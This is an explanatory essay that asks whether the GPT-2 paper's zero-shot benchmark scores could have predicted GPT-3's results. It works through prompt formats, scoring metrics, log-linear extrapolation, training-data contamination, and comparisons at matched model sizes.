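# GPT-2's zero-shot results as a forecast of GPT-3's abilities

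## GPT-2, GPT-3 and what counts as a forecast

In February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested four sizes of the program and reported that the larger ones were better at answering questions, translating and summarising, although nobody had trained them for those tasks. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which works in nearly the same way, is more than a hundred times larger, and did much better still. Deciding whether someone could have forecast GPT-3's results from GPT-2's alone requires a few terms from the field and some agreement on what a forecast is.

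### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word. For example, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities for the word after that. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but English tokens mostly match English words.

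The program is a neural network that computes the probabilities using numbers called parameters. Training takes the network through an enormous amount of text and, at each token, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. People measure a model's size by its number of parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 1.542 billion and the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion.

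The loss is the average error of these predictions. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Suppose the phrase above really does continue with "all". The model gave that word 0.44, so its contribution to the loss is $-\ln 0.44$, about 0.82. Had the next word been "that", at 0.08, the contribution would have been about 2.53. Researchers often report perplexity, $e^L$, in place of the loss. Averaging those two cases gives a loss of 1.67 and a perplexity of 5.3, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely words. Lower is better for both. (Perplexity can also be worked out per word, whatever the tokens are, and two perplexities are comparable only if the unit is the same.)

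A language model can answer questions by continuing a prompt, the text that the user supplies. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". The training text contains many questions followed by answers, so the most probable next word is "Charles", and then "Darwin". Radford and colleagues tested reading comprehension the same way, by supplying a document, the conversation about it so far, and a final "A:". For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary. When they left it out, GPT-2's average summarisation score fell by 6.4 points.

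Radford and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. One can write a translation exercise as a single sequence: an instruction to translate, the English text, and the French text. A purpose-built translation system learns to predict only the last part, while a language model learns to predict all of it, so a model that predicted such sequences perfectly would also translate perfectly. The team rightly called this setting slightly toy-like, since no real training run reaches the perfect optimum and web pages are not tidy exercises. But web pages sometimes contain a French phrase with its English meaning beside it, and the team speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to learn such tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. If so, ability should grow with size, though one can't infer from this argument how fast.

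### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, sorted prompts by how many worked examples they contain. The prompts below follow the English-to-French illustration that Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, gives her students, with one of the words changed. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no example:

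```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
bread => pain
cheese =>
```

In all three, the correct continuation is "fromage" and the model's parameters don't change. Doing a task this way, using whatever the prompt contains, is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the parameters by continuing the training on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples into a few-shot prompt, because that is how many fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take in at once. GPT-2 could take in 1,024.

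The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers use "zero-shot" differently, so the label on a GPT-2 score is not enough to tell which GPT-3 score to compare it with. Radford and colleagues called all of their tests zero-shot, meaning that they had not trained GPT-2 any further on the tasks. But their translation prompts contained example pairs of English and French sentences, and their prompts for factual questions contained example questions with answers. Brown and colleagues said that "one-shot" or "few-shot" describes those cases better. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, a 2020 announcement of another large model, uses "zero shot" to mean answering a question without a passage to look the answer up in.

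Accuracy depends on more than the number of examples in the prompt. Lapata shows that, for the same model, it can vary widely when only the order of the examples or the layout of the prompt changes. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the prompt, so a forecast of the score has to specify both.

### What the scores mean

The two papers use five main measures of task performance. Each runs from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1), and higher is better.

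- F1, the reading-comprehension score, balances how much of the model's answer appears in the reference answer (precision, $P$) against how much of the reference answer the model produced (recall, $R$), as $2PR/(P+R)$; if the reference is "red garden shed" and the model writes "garden shed", $P$ is 1, $R$ is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.
- BLEU, for translation, counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in a human translation, and deducts something if the output is too short.
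- ROUGE, for summaries, measures how far the single words, word pairs and longer sequences of a summary overlap with those of a reference summary.
- Exact match is the share of answers that are the same as an accepted answer, with no credit for being close.
- Accuracy is the share of items on which the model gets the right option or the right word.

Three of these measures reward similarity to someone's wording, which is a weaker standard than being correct. Microsoft calls ROUGE a proxy and concedes that it is known to be flawed for summaries, since there are many ways to write a good one. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests can be measured without the model writing anything. On a test that asks which of ten words belongs in a gap, Radford and colleagues filled the gap with each word in turn, computed the probability of the result, and counted the word that gave the most probable result as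 GPT-2's answer.

A score capped at 100 cannot keep gaining the same number of points with every tenfold increase in parameters, so a straight-line forecast must eventually fail. The practical ceiling is lower because human answers do not match the reference perfectly either. On CoQA, the conversational reading test in the GPT-2 paper, people score about 89 F1.

### From 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters

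GPT-3 was not the next model after GPT-2. Other companies trained several in between.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 5 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 7 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 11 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 113 |

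Language models grew about elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, then tenfold in under four months between Turing-NLG and GPT-3. When BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) covered Turing-NLG that February, Microsoft was calling it the largest language model yet published.

The models released between GPT-2 and GPT-3 only partly show how abilities changed from one to the other. *Megatron-LM* (2019), from NVIDIA, reports the perplexity on Wikipedia text of a model that closely resembles GPT-2, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Microsoft reported the same two measures for Turing-NLG. For question answering and summarising, though, Microsoft trained its model on examples of those tasks, including around four million for summarising. T5 has a different design from the GPT models, and the T5 question-answering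 scores that Brown and colleagues quote for comparison also come from fine-tuned models. So between February 2019 and May 2020, published results added some points to the curve for predicting text but very little to the curves for doing tasks from a prompt alone.

The table also separates two predictions. The first is that somebody would train a model with 175 billion parameters by the middle of 2020, which depended on money, hardware and engineering. Microsoft noted, for example, that a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters does not fit on a single graphics processor, so its engineers had to split Turing-NLG across several. The second is what such a model would do if it existed. GPT-2's scores bear only on the second prediction, so it would be unfair to judge them on the first.

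### Direction, number, new ability

Even the conditional prediction can mean quite different things.

The most modest version of the forecast is that scores will keep rising as the model gets larger. It fails if scores level off or fall, and a gain of one point confirms it as well as a gain of fifty. Still, it was not certain in early 2020. Brown and colleagues mention researchers who had concluded from the latest large models' LAMBADA results that scaling was bringing diminishing returns on that benchmark. Their own stated aim was to "empirically test whether scaling continues to improve performance".

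A forecast of a number commits itself to much more. It has to name the benchmark, the size of the model, the kind of prompt and a margin of error, and it needs a rule for getting from the sizes somebody has measured to the size nobody has. Radford and colleagues supplied the obvious candidate when they wrote that performance improves "in a log-linear fashion" with the capacity of the model. Written out, that is

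$$S = a + b \log_{10} n$$

where $S$ is the score, $n$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the line to the small models. Take invented figures: a score of 20 at 100 million parameters and 30 at 1 billion. The slope $b$ is then 10 points for each tenfold increase, and the line reaches about 52 at 175 billion. With a slope of 12 from the same 30 points it reaches about 57. The real case is a long reach. GPT-2's four sizes span a factor of 13, and GPT-3 lies a further factor of 113 beyond the largest of them, so on a logarithmic scale the extension is nearly twice as long as the stretch anybody had measured. The kind of prompt can matter as much as the slope: GPT-3's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, roughly doubles between the zero-shot and the few-shot setting.

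Scores can't be extrapolated to abilities that nobody had measured. The GPT-2 paper has no test of adding three-digit numbers, for example, so there is no trend to extend. Extrapolation is also difficult where a test exists but every small model scores at chance, because extending a flat line only predicts more scores at chance. Radford and colleagues expected that GPT-2 was still no better than random on many practical tasks. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widens as models grow, so the benefit of examples also changes with size. This could hardly be seen in a single set of GPT-2 scores. A forecast of a new ability has to specify the ability, because a prediction that a model will be surprising is probably true of most large models and cannot be proved wrong.

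An advance forecast is a prediction that somebody published before the GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. Anyone can now fit a line to GPT-2's scores, extend it to 175 billion parameters and compare the result with what GPT-3 achieved. A close match would show that the information needed for the prediction was available in February 2019, but not that anybody used it. A person who fits the line today also already knows which benchmarks turned out well and which prompts to choose. There are therefore two questions to answer for direction, for numbers and for new abilities: what GPT-2's results implied about a model of GPT-3's size, and whether anyone published that prediction before the GPT-3 paper appeared.

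## What the GPT-2 paper measured at four model sizes

In February 2019, a forecaster could use the GPT-2 paper and OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Together they report all the main scores of the largest model. Estimating a trend requires scores from more than one model, but for the three smaller models they give some scores as numbers and many only as points on charts.

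### Four models trained on the same text

Radford and colleagues trained four models of one design:

| Parameters (millions) | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 12 | 768 |
| 345 | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762 | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542 | 48 | 1,600 |

A layer is one stage of the network's calculation, and the width is how many numbers the network carries from one layer to the next for each token. Each model has two to three times as many parameters as the next smaller one, so the sizes lie at roughly equal distances on a logarithmic scale. The smallest matches GPT, OpenAI's model of the year before, and the 345M model matches the largest version of BERT, which Google had published in 2018. All four learned from the same text, so differences between their scores come mainly from size. (The team did tune the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by hand for each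 model.)

The GPT-2 paper's parameter counts are slightly wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), a later OpenAI paper, lists 774 million parameters for the 36-layer model and 124 million for the 12-layer model. Errors of 2% and 6% make little difference on a logarithmic scale, so the original counts are accurate enough for studying a trend.

The GPT-2 team trained the models on WebText, a collection they built for the purpose. They wanted web pages that someone had already found worth reading, so they gathered pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, votes from other users). This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They excluded Wikipedia, because many benchmarks draw on it, and filtered out non-English pages.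 The newest links date from December 2017.

With that much web text, some of the test material could have been in the training data. Radford and colleagues checked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both WebText and the test sets. Across six standard test sets for predicting text, the average overlap was 3.2%, compared with 5.9% between those test sets and their own official training data. On LAMBADA, removing every example with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. They concluded that overlap gives "a small but consistent benefit", which is too small to explain much of the improvement with size.

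### The four tasks on the opening chart

A chart near the front of the GPT-2 paper plots score against model size for four tasks: reading comprehension, French-to-English translation, summarising news and answering factual questions. It is the main evidence for the claim that ability rises with size. The body of the paper explains how the team measured performance on each task, but nearly all the scores there are for the 1,542M-parameter model.

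The team tested reading comprehension on CoQA, with GPT-2 writing the most probable token at every step. It scored 55 F1. Three of the four baseline systems did no better, although all had trained on CoQA's 127,000 question-answer pairs, while a system built on BERT was close to the human score of 89. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were already in WebText, and the team estimated that this overlap raised GPT-2's overall F1 by 0.5 to 1 point. When they read the answers, they found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document, which can earn points on CoQA with very little comprehension.

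GPT-2 did worse at summarising. The team put the cue "TL;DR:" after articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and had the model generate 100 tokens, choosing each from the two most probable. They kept the first three sentences as the summary.

| Summary | ROUGE on word pairs | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Best system trained for the task | 18.68 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 17.66 | 31.55 |
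| GPT-2 with the cue | 8.27 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 8.63 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 4.03 | 15.03 |

On news summarization, GPT-2 beat three sentences picked at random from the article by an average of 0.42 ROUGE points, though it scored lower on matching word pairs. Adding the cue "TL;DR:" after the article raised its average by 6.4 points, so the model did respond to being asked for a summary, but it did not write good ones. Radford and colleagues noticed that it often focused on the end of an article or confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

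The only separate measurement of a smaller model on this task comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who ran the 774M model on the same benchmark with the same cue and got an average ROUGE of 20.63. The 0.77-point gap between that and the larger model's 21.40 may not come from doubling the model's size. Ziegler and colleagues cut the articles to 500 tokens, allowed summaries of up to 75 tokens and sampled words by a different rule, and any of these differences could shift the score by that much. They also checked 30 of the 774M model's summaries against the articles and found only six that made no unsupported statement, so ROUGE scores in this range don't show whether a summary is accurate.

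In translation, with example pairs in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution with a bilingual word list that earlier researchers had derived automatically. From French to English, the direction on the chart, it did better, scoring 11.5, which the team attributed to its much stronger grasp of English. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Even 11.5 surprised the team, since they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French left, some 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had typically used. Because the score depends on this stray French, a forecast for the next model has to consider its training text as well as its size.

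Factual questions came from Natural Questions, again with examples in the prompt. GPT-2 got 4.1% exactly right, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model, so the smallest must have scored about 0.8%. This is consistent with the paper's statement that the smallest model did no better than the 1.0% available from always giving the most common answer to each type of question (who, what, where and so on). Systems that look answers up in documents scored 30 to 50%. The probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers were informative: it was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Alec Radford, the paper's lead author, also tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, though the footnote first reports 17 by including three he thought he should have got.

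Natural Questions is the only task on the chart for which the paper's text gives a figure for a smaller model's score. The text covers only the smallest and largest models, and two scores can't show whether the trend between them is linear. For CoQA, translation and summarising, the three smaller models' scores appear only as points on the chart, and nobody seems to have published a reading of those points. Getting numbers means measuring them off the chart or running the models again. In February 2019 outsiders could run only the smallest model, because OpenAI held back the others out of concern about misuse. It released the 345M model that May, but then shared the two largest only with selected partners.

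### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve using common sense. In "The jar would not fit on the shelf because it was too tall", "it" refers to the jar. Replacing "tall" with "low" makes "it" refer to the shelf. GPT-2 resolved 70.70% of the 273 schemas in the standard set, and the previous record was 63.7%. Random guessing gets 50% and people get over 92%.

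Radford and colleagues took their method from Trinh and Le's *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), whose best combination of models had reached 61.5%. The method replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and picks the version to which the language model assigns the higher probability. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. Partial scoring uses only the words after the pronoun, which prevents a candidate from being chosen just because it is a common word.

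The GPT-2 paper charts both kinds of scoring at all four sizes but states only one value, 70.70%. Fifteen months later, *WinoWhy* (2020), a study of what knowledge the schemas require, reported results on the same 273 questions for two smaller versions of GPT-2. The one it calls "Large" is presumably the 774M model, which OpenAI released under that name.

| Model | Full scoring | Partial scoring |
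|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.75% | 53.48% |
| GPT-2 large | 59.34% | 69.23% |

The small model scores barely above chance under either scoring method. Accuracy rises with model size by nearly 16 points under partial scoring and by less than 7 under full scoring. The models and questions are the same in both cases, so how steeply accuracy rises depends heavily on the scoring method.

The test also has only 273 questions. At a true accuracy of around 70%, luck alone produces a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the gap between 69.23% and 70.70% is four questions. Radford and colleagues warned about the size of the set and referred readers to a critical analysis by Trichelair and colleagues. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) summarises that analysis as tracing the success of Trinh and Le's combined models largely to imperfections in the 273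 questions. Memorised answers are a smaller worry, because the GPT-2 team found only one schema that appeared in WebText in a context that gave the answer away.

### The scores in print for all four models

Only one table in the GPT-2 paper lists results at all four sizes. It covers language modelling (predicting text) and two similar tests. In LAMBADA, a model predicts a passage's last word, a word that people can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. In the Children's Book Test, it chooses from ten options to fill a gap in a passage, and the categories of missing word include common nouns and names.

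| Parameters (millions) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity | Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | Children's Book Test, names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 45.99 | 35.13 | 87.65 | 83.4 |
| 345 | 55.48 | 15.60 | 92.35 | 87.1 |
| 762 | 60.12 | 10.87 | 93.45 | 88.0 |
| 1,542 | 63.24 | 8.63 | 93.30 | 89.05 |
| Previous record | 59.23 | 99.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| People | over 95 | about 1 to 2 | 96 | 92 |

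The paper's table also covers six other text datasets, and error falls on all six with each increase in model size. The largest model beat the previous record on five of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose makers had shuffled its sentences, which removed any context longer than a sentence.

The LAMBADA accuracies depend on whether the model's predictions are filtered. The largest GPT-2 model scored 52.66% without a filter. Many of its mistakes were words that could sensibly come next but could not end the sentence, so the team added a filter that excludes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", which raised accuracy to 63.24%. The smaller models' figures presumably include the filter too. *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a post by a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, records an attempt to reproduce the smallest model's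 45.99% with a standard testing program, which gave 32.56%. The missing filter may well explain most of that gap, since it added a similar 10.6 points to the largest model's accuracy. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who took a starting point from one procedure and checked the forecast with another could be wrong by more than ten points even with the trend right.

### Testing the log-linear claim

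The paper's abstract makes its log-linear claim for performance "across tasks". If the claim held for LAMBADA, each tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of points. The step from 117 to 345 million gives

$$\frac{55.48 - 45.99}{\log_{10}(345/117)} = \frac{9.49}{0.470} \approx 20.2$$

points per tenfold increase. The same calculation gives 13.5 for the step from 345 to 762 million, and 10.2 from 762 to 1,542 million. The rate has halved within the range that the team measured. Someone who drew a straight line through the two smallest models would have expected about 68.6% from the largest, more than five points too high.

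A ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain the shrinking gains on LAMBADA, since people score over 95% and GPT-2 scores 63%. The use of accuracy as the metric doesn't explain them either, because the fall in loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) per tenfold increase in parameters also shrinks, from 1.73 to 1.05 to 0.75. On the common nouns of the Children's Book Test, the largest model does slightly worse than the 762M one, though at 93% there is little room to improve.

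Radford and colleagues may well be referring to the opening chart when they write "across tasks", and scores on its four tasks could follow straighter lines than LAMBADA does. But the paper gives no slope, equation or measure of fit for any of them. They compared their results with an earlier study by Hestness and colleagues of how error falls with the size of a model and its data, called their own "much noisier across tasks", and said only that similar trends seem to continue past a billion parameters. So "log-linear" describes how the charts look. Extending the curves to 175 billion parameters gives very different answers depending on whether one assumes a log-linear trend or follows the LAMBADA figures.

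### What the team expected from a larger model

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's summarising "only rudimentary" by the usual measures and its zero-shot performance in general far from usable in practice. They observed that language models start to beat trivial baselines on question answering and translation only once they have enough capacity.

The GPT-2 paper also reported that all four models were still underfitting WebText, meaning they had not yet learned all they could from their training text. Error on the training text and error on text held back from training were nearly the same and fell together as the models grew, and the error on held-back text was still falling when training stopped. This suggests that a larger model would do better, because error had not levelled off as the models grew. It also means that each score in the table is somewhat lower than a model of that size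 could reach with longer training, possibly by a different amount at each size. If the largest model had the most left to learn, stopping early would explain some of the slowdown on LAMBADA, but the paper has no training curves that could settle this.

The team planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on standard benchmarks next, since nobody knew how well it would then perform. OpenAI came closest to a forecast in its announcement, where it reasoned that tasks such as translation are part of the general problem of predicting text, and that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". It added that others had published similar hypotheses. OpenAI predicted improvement there without specifying a benchmark, model size or score, and the paper has no numerical prediction for a larger model either.

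## Choosing the GPT-3 scores to compare with GPT-2's

GPT-3 answers 14.6% of Natural Questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, 23.0% with one, and 29.9% with 64. GPT-2 answered 4.1%, so GPT-3's gain is 10.5 points with no examples and 25.8 with 64. A forecast that is accurate for the first score would be far too low for the last. Anyone testing a forecast should first choose which GPT-3 score to use, based on what GPT-2's prompt contained.

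### Matching the prompts

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to translate by giving it example sentence pairs, each joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. Brown and colleagues used almost the same format for GPT-3's one-shot and few-shot translation prompts, but their zero-shot prompt is a question asking for the translation. GPT-2's score should therefore be compared with GPT-3's few-shot score, even though the GPT-2 paper called its test zero-shot. The same goes for Natural Questions, where GPT-2's prompt also began with examples.

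For CoQA, GPT-3's zero-shot score is the one to compare with GPT-2's. This is less obvious because the conversation in GPT-2's prompt includes answered questions, which could pass for worked examples. But GPT-3's prompt includes the same conversation. The sample prompt that Brown and colleagues print has a passage about Helsinki, then three answered questions, then a fourth for the model to answer. Together these make up one test item, and a worked example would be another such item placed before it.

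Bold marks the closest match in each row:

| Task | What GPT-2's prompt contained | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | Passage and conversation so far | 55 | **81.5** | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions (%) | Example questions with answers | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | **29.9** |
| French to English (BLEU) | Example sentence pairs | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | **39.2** |
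| English to French (BLEU) | Example sentence pairs | 5 | 25.2 | 28.3 | **32.6** |
| LAMBADA (%) | Passage only | 63.24 with filter, 52.66 without | **76.2** | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Winograd schemas (%) | Schema only | 70.70 | **88.3** | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The match is only approximate for the three rows with examples, because Radford and colleagues don't give the number of examples, and Brown and colleagues used 64. If GPT-2 saw only three or four, the fair GPT-3 score lies between the one-shot and few-shot columns. Where a benchmark had development data, Brown and colleagues also tried several numbers of examples on it and used the best number for the final test.

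Matching by label instead produces some absurd results. In French-to-English translation, the GPT-3 family's 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 3.13 BLEU zero-shot, so it appears far worse than GPT-2, which is about the same size and had seen hardly any French. With 64 examples it scores 31.1. The zero-shot scores also change erratically as the models grow: 20.6 at 2.7 billion parameters, 15.1 at 6.7 billion, 21.8 at 13 billion and 21.2 at 175 billion. Judging by these scores, translation into English would seem to stop improving at 13 billion parameters, but the few-shot scores rise at every step.

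GPT-3's few-shot score on LAMBADA is a misleading comparison with GPT-2's score. GPT-2's team used a stop-word filter to rule out words that couldn't end the passage. Brown and colleagues instead put a blank at the end of each passage and showed the model 15 completed examples, from which it could infer that exactly one word was missing. GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way and 77.8% in a run without the blanks, apparently still with examples. So most of the gain over its zero-shot score of 76.2% comes from the blank, which GPT-2 never had. On Winograd schemas the choice of score hardly matters, since GPT-3's three scores differ by at most four questions out of 273.

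GPT-2's results are little help in forecasting GPT-3's best score across all prompts on CoQA and LAMBADA, because the GPT-2 paper has no scores on those tasks with examples in the prompt. Nobody in 2019 knew how much examples would help a larger model either, and that gain itself grows with size. One could still argue for using GPT-3's best score, which is a reasonable thing to forecast, since a reader in 2019 who wanted to know what a giant language model would be able to do might not have cared how the testers phrased the request.

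### What changed besides size

Even with matched prompts, GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in more than their number of parameters. Brown and colleagues describe their method as similar to GPT-2's, but with a larger model, a larger and more varied dataset, and longer training.

The difference in training text matters most. GPT-2 was trained only on WebText, while GPT-3's training text was roughly 60% Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 22% an enlarged WebText, 16% books and 3% English Wikipedia. Common Crawl contains a lot of junk, so the GPT-3 team trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to decide which pages to keep.

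GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over. WebText, GPT-2's training data, excludes it. Brown and colleagues observe that the questions in Natural Questions tend to be about fine details in Wikipedia articles, so GPT-3 had been trained on the source of many of the answers, while GPT-2 had not, except where other websites repeated the facts.

The difference in French text may be larger still. Brown and colleagues dropped the filter that had left GPT-2 with only about 10 megabytes of French, because their model had the capacity to learn more, and about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text are not English. A forecaster who knew only the next model's size could not have known about this change in the training data.

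There are several smaller differences in testing:

- GPT-3's prompts can be twice as long, so they hold more worked examples.
- To write an answer or a translation, GPT-3 used beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial answers at each step. For CoQA and translation, GPT-2 took the single most probable token every time, which can commit it to a poor sentence.
- Radford and colleagues don't name the program with which they computed BLEU. The choice is important: GPT-3's few-shot English-to-French score is 32.6 with one standard program and 39.9 with another.
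- GPT-2's Natural Questions examples come from the development set, while GPT-3's score comes from the test set.

GPT-3's score on a test is also suspect if the test was in its training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left many in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they marked every test item that shared a long enough run of words with the training text (the required length was never more than 13 words). They then scored GPT-3 again on only the unmarked items, in the few-shot setting with a new random choice of examples.

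| Task | Items with overlap | GPT-3 on all items | GPT-3 on items without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 5,107 of 7,983 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 52 of 3,610 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 411 of 3,003 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Winograd schemas (%) | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 86.2 |

The BLEU figures here come from the more generous scoring program. Overlap seems to have added almost nothing on four of the five tasks. Winograd is less certain, because the team found 132 of the schemas in the training text, though in a different format. The score dropped by 2.4 points on the 109 remaining schemas, which is fewer than three questions. The gain over GPT-2 is nearly 18 points, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of it. The team acknowledges that the unmarked items might happen to be easier, which could hide an effect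 of memorisation.

Contamination did more harm by removing benchmarks from the comparison. The GPT-2 paper gives ten columns of scores for all four model sizes, and the GPT-3 paper continues only three of them: LAMBADA accuracy, LAMBADA perplexity, and perplexity on Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. GPT-3's perplexity on Penn Treebank is 20.5, against GPT-2's 35.76. Brown and colleagues dropped the other seven columns, which include the Children's Book Test and all the Wikipedia datasets, after finding most or all of the benchmarks' text in the training data. The dropped scores were among those for which a 2019 forecaster had the best evidence of a trend.

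### A GPT-3 model of GPT-2's size

Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models on the same text as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and gave them the same tests. One has 1.3 billion parameters, about 14% fewer than the largest GPT-2, which makes it a useful control. If size alone explained GPT-3's gains, this model would score about the same as GPT-2 or slightly worse. Any lead over GPT-2 must come from differences in the text, the training or the testing.

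The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and GPT-2 took similar amounts of compute to train. Brown and colleagues give 27.5 petaflop/s-days for the GPT-3 model and "tens" for GPT-2, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations per second. The GPT-3 model has 24 wide layers and GPT-2 has 48 narrower ones, but earlier work suggested that loss isn't very sensitive to a model's shape within reasonable limits.

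The next table uses the matched prompt for each task. The last column shows what share of the gain from GPT-2 to the full GPT-3 was already present in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

| Task and prompt | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | GPT-3 family, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Share of gain at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, zero-shot (F1) | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 39% |
| Natural Questions, few-shot (%) | 4.1 | 9.72 | 29.9 | 22% |
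| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 | 71% |
| English to French, few-shot (BLEU) | 5 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 60% |
| Winograd schemas, zero-shot (%) | 70.70 | 76.9 | 88.3 | 35% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter control beats GPT-2 on every row. In translation, well over half of the apparent progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 happened with no increase in size. The number of examples in the prompt can't account for this gain, because the control scores 26.3 from French to English with one example, more than double GPT-2's result. Beam search may have contributed a little. The obvious explanation is that GPT-3's training text contained a useful amount of French, and extrapolating from GPT-2's translation scores could not have predicted that.

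On CoQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scores 65.3 with no examples and 66.8 with five, so the examples hardly matter at this size. Its ten-point lead over GPT-2 must come from either better training or beam search.

Natural Questions is harder to interpret because GPT-2's 4.1% came from an unknown number of examples. The 1.3-billion-parameter control answers 4.40% correctly with no examples, 5.43% with one and 9.72% with 64. If GPT-2 had only a few, much of the control's lead may be due to having more examples, and Wikipedia may have helped less than one would expect. Either way, the lead is small beside the further 20 points that GPT-3 gained between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, so most of the improvement on this task comes from size.

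LAMBADA at first seems to contradict all of this. The 1.3-billion model scores 63.6% zero-shot and GPT-2 scored 63.24%, which looks like a clean demonstration that only size matters. Both papers give LAMBADA scores for four nearly equal pairs of models, so one can check this more closely than the other tasks allow:

| Parameters, GPT-2 / GPT-3 family (millions) | GPT-2 accuracy (%) | GPT-3 family accuracy (%) | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 family perplexity |
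|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 / 125 | 45.99 | 42.7 | 35.13 | 18.6 |
| 345 / 350 | 55.48 | 54.3 | 15.60 | 9.09 |
| 762 / 760 | 60.12 | 60.4 | 10.87 | 6.53 |
| 1,542 / 1,300 | 63.24 | 63.6 | 8.63 | 5.44 |

The accuracies nearly agree at every size, but GPT-3's models give the right word a much higher probability than GPT-2's models of the same size, as their perplexities show. Measuring perplexity involves no worked examples or beam search, so the difference must come from the text or the training. Predictions that much better would normally produce more right answers.

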